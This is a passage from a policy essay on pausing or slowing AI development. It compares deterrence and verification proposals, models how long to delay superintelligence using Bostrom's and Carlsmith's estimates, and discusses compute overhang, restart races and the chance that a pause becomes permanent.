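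The G20 has no permanent staff and no power to enforce what its members sign. A compact would still be useful if it led governments to demand the same incident reports and outside tests, because each could then compare its rival's results with its own. Trump's opposition to global rules is the most obvious obstacle, but Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

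### What would end each restraint

| Question | Threats of sabotage | Mazarr's proposal | The talks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival's bid for dominance | None; the promises apply at once | A serious incident leads to a warning |
| Restrained activity | AI projects that rivals consider dangerous | Attacks on AI projects | Major military action without a human |
| Enforcer | Each state, against the others | Each state, by making attacks futile | None named |
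| Release condition | Verification, loosely described | None | None |

Only MAIM holds back AI development itself. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They expect states that want more capable AI to accept inspections, because projects open to inspection are less likely to be sabotaged. This comes close to making working verification the condition for lifting the hold on development, but working verification would be little evidence that the AI is safe.

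Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to stay near that figure when they consider letting AI improve itself, but fear that competition could push officials to accept a risk above 10%. Compton's limit is almost seven times stricter than the yearly reactor standard in the conditional treaty, and nobody can measure AI risks that precisely.

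Under MAIM, any rival able to disable a project may do so if it considers the risk unacceptable, even if every other country is satisfied. This gives each capable state something like a veto, so in practice the most nervous of them would decide whether a project could continue. The restraint could last much longer than most governments wanted, or end abruptly if one of them learned how to protect its data centres.

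Mazarr's proposal doesn't need a release condition, because it lets AI development continue. The Manchester Compact has none either, and it treats human control of AI as a lasting principle. The US–China dialogue could produce a release condition if the two governments ever agreed to slow AI development. The testing methods they plan to exchange could then provide some of the evidence for lifting the limits.

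### How fear of losing could start a crisis

Turbulence between rival states could lead to war. A government that expects to lose everything next year may prefer to fight now, even if it thinks its chances are poor. Suppose it counts a rival's victory in AI as a loss of 100 and the retaliation for an attack as a loss of 20. Attacking then makes sense if the rival's chance of winning without an attack, multiplied by the attack's chance of success, is above 20%.

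| Chance that an attack works | The government attacks if it puts the rival's chance of winning above |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% |

The resilience that Mazarr recommends makes attacks less likely to work, so a government would have to be much more frightened before trying one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberweapons, which have the opposite effect. They would reply that such weapons discourage the rival from racing, which lowers its chance of winning. But the weapons can discourage the rival only if it knows about them, and states usually keep them secret so that the target can't repair the flaws they exploit.

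Sabotage is even more tempting when it draws little retaliation. If retaliation for covert hacking meant a loss of only 5, and the hacking worked half the time, a government would use it whenever it put the rival's chance above 10%. Sabotage might then become routine, and each discovery would make the next crisis worse.

Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking this way yet. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This is reassuring, but one surprising model could change these beliefs.

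A joint slowdown would calm the fear by making any lead less dangerous. If AI capabilities double every twelve months, a country six months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's capability. The same lead means four times the capability if doubling takes three months, and 64 times if it takes one month. Slower progress also gives intelligence agencies longer to check a worrying report before their government acts on it.

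If the leader slows down alone, the effect is less certain. China might feel safer, or its developers might speed up because they see a chance to overtake. If they sped up, American politicians would fear that they were giving away their lead, and might end the slowdown abruptly or restrict China by other means.

Amodei's plan tries to avoid this by combining a slowdown in democracies with tighter controls on chip exports. That protects the American lead, but Chinese officials could see it as a way to keep their country in second place. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the American plan in 1946. A country that expects a freeze to make its weakness permanent has a reason to act before the freeze begins.

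The US government is already tightening the controls, though without slowing its own companies. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test a fragile détente. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its own. If China succeeds, the United States will be less able to slow Chinese AI from outside and will depend more on Beijing's consent.

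Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If either government decides to slow down, it could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by telling the other in advance what it will limit and how outsiders can check.

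## How long to wait, and what happens when a pause ends

If the United States and China agreed to hold back AI, they would have to decide how long to wait. Delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but about 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. How a pause ends also matters, because chips and research can accumulate during it and investors can leave.

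### A simple model of delay

Suppose that only people now alive count, that safe superintelligence would end ordinary death and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Let *m* be the yearly death rate that safe superintelligence would end, and *p*(*t*) the chance of catastrophe if someone builds it after *t* years. Each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

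The first factor shrinks as people die waiting, and the second grows as safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as −*p*′(*t*), the rate at which the risk of catastrophe is falling, is greater than *m*(1 − *p*(*t*)), the death rate multiplied by the probability that the launch would go well. Deaths during the wait count only if the launch would have gone well, because a catastrophe would have killed those people anyway.

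The table uses illustrative numbers. The death rate is 0.75% a year, roughly the share of the world's population that dies annually, and the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%.

| Years of waiting | Chance of survival if the risk halves every 5 years | If it halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 87% | 78% |
| 10 | 88% | 77% |
| 20 | 85% | 73% |
| 30 | 80% | 69% |

With the faster progress, the risk at first falls by about 2.8 percentage points a year, while the loss from waiting is 0.6 points a year. The yearly fall in risk shrinks to equal that loss after about ten years, when the remaining risk is 5%. With the slower progress, the risk falls by less than 0.3 points a year, so the loss from waiting is greater than the benefit even at the start.

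The model leaves out future generations, the quality of people's lives, other global dangers, and catastrophes that leave survivors. It holds the death rate constant, although the rate rises as any fixed group of people ages. It also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) applied much the same rule to humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Selfish developers who want to survive should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques may not always help, because they could lead such a developer to launch sooner.

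### Bostrom's estimate for people now alive

The most detailed model of this kind is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by one of the three researchers who named conditional stabilisation. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy if the risk of extinction were below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

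Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a constant rate *r*, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports these results, among others:

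| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Each fall in risk is relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a slow or moderate rate. If it falls very fast, a launch is soon safe enough, and if it falls very slowly, waiting is usually pointless.

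Other assumptions change these waits but not the overall pattern. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also assumed to be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding some aversion to risk raises it to 8.4. After that wait, the launch still has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

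Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of human-level work, because researchers can study the system itself and use it in their research. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% in under four months and to 10.5% after another year, but would then take five more years to reach 8%. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it widely.

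Another version of the model adds safety tests. The true risk is unknown, and each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. In one scenario, basing the launch on test results instead of a fixed date lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk. These findings support release conditions based on evidence over fixed expiry dates, provided the people in charge respond to the evidence.

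The best date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many governments try to do, therefore shortens the wait. Effective treatments for ageing would lengthen it, because people could wait much longer and still live to benefit.

The main dispute about the numbers concerns the death rate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses 0.75% a year and, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), considers Bostrom's 2.5% a significant overestimate. In the simple model above, using 2.5% instead of 0.75% would cut the best wait from ten years to about two.

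Each figure is right for a different length of wait. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths this year, more than three times the real number. A constant rate of 0.75% would mean that people live another 133 years on average, which is far too long. The real rate starts near Carlsmith's figure and rises as people age, so the best wait in the example is probably closer to ten years than to two.

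Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the analysis does imply that people now alive should accept risks of extinction that no safety regulator would allow, so it matters a great deal whether people now alive are the only ones who count.

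### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), also counts people who could live in the future. It points out that an advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a vast amount of good. But it concludes that standard utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible, should maximise the chance that such a civilisation ever exists rather than try to reach it sooner.

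Suppose a good future would last a billion years. A ten-year delay would shorten it by one part in 100 million, while a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction would reduce its expected length by one part in 100. Cutting the risk by one point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years. The two papers are compatible because the first counts everyone who could ever live and the second counts only people alive today.

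Waiting can still be dangerous for future generations, since a war or an engineered pandemic might end civilisation first. Carlsmith estimates this risk at about 0.1% a year without AI. If safe superintelligence would remove the risk, the simple model can use that figure in place of the death rate. The risk from AI again starts at 20%.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait if the AI risk halves every 5 years | If it halves every 50 years |
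|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 2 years | No wait |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 10 years | No wait |
| 0.1% (end of civilisation) | 24 years | 79 years |

If safety progress is slow, the best wait could be zero or most of a century, depending on whose interests are counted. Carlsmith, who gives future generations a lot of weight, concludes that a well-coordinated world would delay for at least a few years and perhaps much longer. Another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, which he thinks would be easy at first.

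The same reasoning counts against extremely demanding release conditions. If AI risk is down to 0.5% and falling by a tenth of its value each year, another year of waiting removes 0.05 percentage points of AI risk but adds 0.1 points of other risk. Waiting for a formal proof of safety would then increase the total risk to humanity.

### Why the risk might not fall

All these waits assume that the risk falls during a pause. The risk may fall very little if safety researchers need frontier models to study. Amodei thinks extra time is more useful now than it would have been in 2023 for the same reason. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* partly accepts this point. The campaign group would let an authority approve some training runs if developers could show that the runs were safe. But to show this, developers would need some of the knowledge that the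 runs are meant to produce.

Bostrom proposes pausing late, when the dangerous system exists. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, doubts that this would be easier than pausing early. A company close to finishing such a system would have the most to gain by carrying on, and spies might already have copied its work. Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. A late pause may add more safety per month, but only if governments can still impose one.

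Less careful developers can also catch up during a pause. Suppose a careful leader could cut its own risk from 20% to 10% by waiting five years, but a careless rival would create a risk of 40%. Leaving aside deaths during the wait, the pause raises the overall risk if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a paused leader, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow progress in algorithms, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

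To stop others from catching up during a pause, PauseAI proposes a treaty, tracking of chip sales, and keeping the pause in place until developers can build provably safe AI. If every country complied, nobody could build an unsafe system first. Countries that did not comply could still catch up, and a longer pause would give them more time.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress on safety itself and the ability to judge how risky the next step is. He argues that if people admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive, refusing to prepare for one amounts to planning to die if one turns out to be necessary. He wants governments to build the means of slowing down even if they do not yet use them.

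He is more hopeful about cooperation than the usual picture of an arms race suggests. In one of his examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes ahead and 60% if its rival does so first, but 10% if both go slowly. Each country then has good reason to go slowly if it expects the other to.

The extra time would go mainly to alignment research, much of it done by AI systems, which could do far more of this work than the few human specialists. Some people would rather use a pause to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem themselves. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade even with AI's help. Digital copies of human brains could work faster, but he thinks the technology is still far off. Society could also use the time to prepare for biological attacks and other dangers from AI.

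Carlsmith prefers something like a responsible scaling policy, with a safety standard for each new level of capability, to a single long pause. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's evidence without revealing its secrets, as regulators do for aircraft and medicines. This is much harder between rival countries, because an American company might have to show its best methods to an international body with Chinese staff to get approval for its next model. If the methods leaked, they would help any secret project and shorten the time the pause could hold.

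He worries most that this need for shared control could put a great deal of power in a few hands. Countries may merge their AI projects, or one country may use overwhelming military power to restrain the rest. A badly designed slowdown could also let authoritarian states overtake democracies.

Bostrom adds that even attempting a pause could backfire in several ways. An exemption for national security would move AI work into the armed forces. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. Campaigning for a pause could make the subject so divisive that governments could no longer pass sensible rules.

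Carlsmith still supports serious efforts at restraint, but he rejects the view that safety advocates should abandon alignment research to work only on restraint. He thinks limits on computing power could hold for a few years, but that a pause lasting decades would probably fail. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If both are right, no achievable pause would be long enough to make the risk very small, and people would have to choose how much risk to accept when a pause ended.

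Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. The pause could therefore end while superintelligence was still unsafe, because continuing it would be worse.

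### Overhang

A pause can also create an overhang, which is a stock of chips or research that builds up during the pause and allows a sudden jump in development when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and governments ban larger training runs for three years but let factories keep making chips. Companies would use the new chips to run existing models for customers, then switch them to training when the ban ended.

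| Year | No pause | Pause on training only | Pause on training and chipmaking | Pause on training, then a limit that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 8 |

The figures give the size of the largest training run so far as a multiple of the largest before the pause. In the second column, this rises from 1 to 8 in a single step. If better algorithms also cut the necessary computing power threefold each year for three years, the step would be equivalent to a 216-fold increase in computing power (8 × 27).

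AI in the paused world is never more advanced than it would have been without a pause, so overhang does not cancel the years that safety researchers gain. But nobody gets to study models of sizes 2 and 4, find their faults and adapt to them before size 8 arrives. If the intermediate models would have given clear warnings, a pause followed by a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware and governments can no longer control it.

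PauseAI thinks there are strong arguments that overhang is unlikely, but would also pause improvements in chips. It quotes an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much after three years and 16 times as much after ten, and any increase in the number of chips would add to the total computing power available. Stopping chip production would prevent most of the hardware build-up, but it would also deprive people of chips for harmless uses and would not stop algorithms from improving.

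Gradual release does not require closing factories. In the last column, the limit rises one step a year, and safety tests could decide whether each step goes ahead. But governments would have to keep enforcing the limit after announcing that the pause was over, when much larger stocks of chips would be available to anyone who wanted to break it.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay from June 2026, proposes adjustable limits on the computing power used for AI research, with a tax on deploying models that reach certain levels of capability. It argues that a full pause does not gain the most time at the stages when time matters most. If developers kept moving slowly, they would have less stored-up progress to release at once than after a full pause.

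### The restart

Even a small overhang could make the restart turbulent. During a pause on training, companies could still compete by buying chips, hiring researchers and preparing their next training run. A company with a mediocre model but a large stock of chips might overtake the previous leader within months. The leader would expect this and stockpile too. Each company would then have reason to start training on the first permitted day, before anyone had learned from a smaller run.

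Safety reviewers would face the same rush. Suppose five companies each submit a new model when the pause ends, and a licensing body needs two months to review each model and can review only one at a time. The last company would wait ten months while its competitors sell their new models, and it would probably press for a shorter review or a temporary exemption. Governments could reduce this pressure by training reviewers during the pause and holding back all five models until the last review is complete.

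If a pause ends because a country breaks the agreement, nobody will have time to make such arrangements. Governments that have agreed on emergency rules in advance could at least keep some testing and incident reporting in place. Otherwise the race would resume with more chips, less trust and little recent experience of new models.

### A pause that never ends

Some people fear that AI development would never resume after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. On this view, investment depends on momentum and frightened investors would be hard to win back, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. Since wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, wolajacy concludes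 that people should go ahead now.

This argument conflicts with the fear of overhang. If investors leave, companies will buy few new chips, so little unused hardware will have built up by the end of the pause. If investors keep funding chip purchases, restarting will be easy. A pause cannot bring both problems in their worst form, though it could bring some of each, for instance if algorithms kept improving while chip factories closed.

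History gives some support to each side. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research also ended. But American companies started building almost no nuclear reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s because of high costs and public fear, even though no national law banned them.

Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. He compares this to a swimmer who always wants to put off entering cold water for another minute. Leaders who sincerely meant to launch eventually could keep postponing in the same way, and so could their successors, if each new group was healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition would normally prevent this, but a global authority with no competitors could postpone indefinitely.

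In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace considers a very long stop unlikely, because people will not forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable. Grace compares fearing such a stop to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. Grace also questions why the present generation should take huge risks to keep the decision from later ones. Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that a pause would probably be permanent, but even a small chance of permanence can matter.

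Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If never building superintelligence were as bad as a catastrophe, the pause would be worthwhile only if it had less than an 11% chance of becoming permanent. If life without superintelligence were half as good as life with a safe one, that limit would rise to 25%. So people who are fairly content with the world as it is should worry much less about a pause becoming permanent than wolajacy does.

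PauseAI responds to the fear by promising to state when development should resume. It wants a broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, and suggests they should resume once provably safe AI becomes possible. It would ban only the largest general models, so people could keep using narrow AI for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

A condition for ending a pause helps only if someone can meet it, and nobody knows whether systems like today's can be proved safe. Requiring such a proof could therefore produce the permanent ban that the condition is meant to prevent. The exemption for narrow AI limits what people would lose in that case, but PauseAI's ban would still stop nearly all new general-purpose models, because it covers any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4.

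A pause by one company is much less likely to become permanent. Bostrom notes that a frontrunner that uses up its lead on safety work can delay only until a competitor catches up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop frontier training, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. The company would keep its staff and income, so its investors would have less reason to leave.

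Governments could guard against a global pause becoming permanent by making it lapse unless they renewed it every year or two. At each renewal, they could publish estimates of how far the risk had fallen and how much would be lost by waiting another year, and continue only if they expected to gain more than they lost. They would need to estimate both to within a few tenths of a percentage point, which nobody can yet do.
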